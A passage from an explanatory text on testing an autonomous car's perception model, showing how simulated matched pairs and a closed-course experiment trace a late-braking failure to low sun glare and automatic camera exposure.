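**Plain scenes.** The team recreates the encounter without sun or shadows and runs 1,000 versions with different speeds and distances. If the system is modular, the team also runs each version with the pedestrian's true position sent directly to the planner. Late braking in those runs would point to a planning fault or an unavoidable crash, either of which could explain the failure without glare. If the car stops in time in versions close to the recorded encounter, speed and distance alone don't explain the failure, provided the team reconstructed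 them accurately.

If the car brakes late only with plain images, the result is ambiguous, because the model may not recognise a plainly drawn pedestrian. Passing the plain test doesn't rule out a problem with glare. In this example, the car passes most versions, and the team selects 100 that it only narrowly passes.

The team should run every low-sun scene in the realistic engine rather than let an unadapted classifier like SimFusion's choose the simulator. For emergency braking, that classifier's only inputs were the two speeds and the distance. It would therefore predict the same chance of agreement with and without glare, and might send a glare scene to a simulator that can't draw glare.

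**Matched pairs in a realistic engine.** The team renders the 100 encounters with the sun low and ahead of the car, and switches the lens effects and the shadows on and off independently. The table shows how many encounters end in late braking.

| | Shadows off | Shadows on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lens effects off | 3 | 4 |
| Lens effects on | 21 | 23 |

With shadows on, 20 encounters fail only with the lens effects and one fails only without them. If the lens effects made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about twice in 100,000 experiments. Both images in each pair show the same street, traffic and pedestrian, so the team can rule these out as the cause of the difference. Shadows add only one or two failures, so the team can also rule them out as the main cause in these scenes.

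The team then repeats the test with both effects on but the camera's exposure fixed, and the number of failures falls from 23 to 8. Most of the failures therefore come from the camera darkening the whole image in response to the bright glow. The team chose encounters that the car had only barely passed, so the 23% does not estimate how often the model fails in glare. The engine also draws the glow onto the image, so the model may be reacting to something a real lens would not produce.

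To check this on real images, the team has a human drive the car towards a dummy pedestrian on a closed course and records the model's output without letting it control the car. The team chooses a time when the sun is just above the camera's field of view. On every second pass, a small board shades the lens without covering any of the image. The sun moves about a quarter of a degree per minute, so alternating shaded and unshaded passes keeps its position similar in the two groups. The test should use the compressed version of the model that runs in the car.

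Suppose the model detects the dummy at an average distance of 31 metres with the board and 22 metres without it, and the difference is much larger than the variation between passes. The team can then rule out that the effect exists only in simulation. If the board makes no difference, the simulated glow may be too strong, or the sun may have been weaker during the test than on the day of the failure. The team could measure how the real lens scatters light and repeat the second stage with that pattern.

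Even if the results matched, the team would not know whether the real camera's exposure was responsible, as it was in simulation. They could find out by fixing the exposure on the real camera too.

The real test measures detection distance but not whether the car would have hit anyone. To find out, the team can return to the simplest simulator and withhold the pedestrian's position from the planner until the car is 22 metres away (with glare) or 31 metres away (without glare). With the reaction time and braking from the earlier example of the child between parked cars, a car needs 19 metres to stop from 50 kilometres per hour and 26 metres from 60. If the detection distances are the same at both speeds, glare would cause a collision at 60 kilometres per hour but not at 50.
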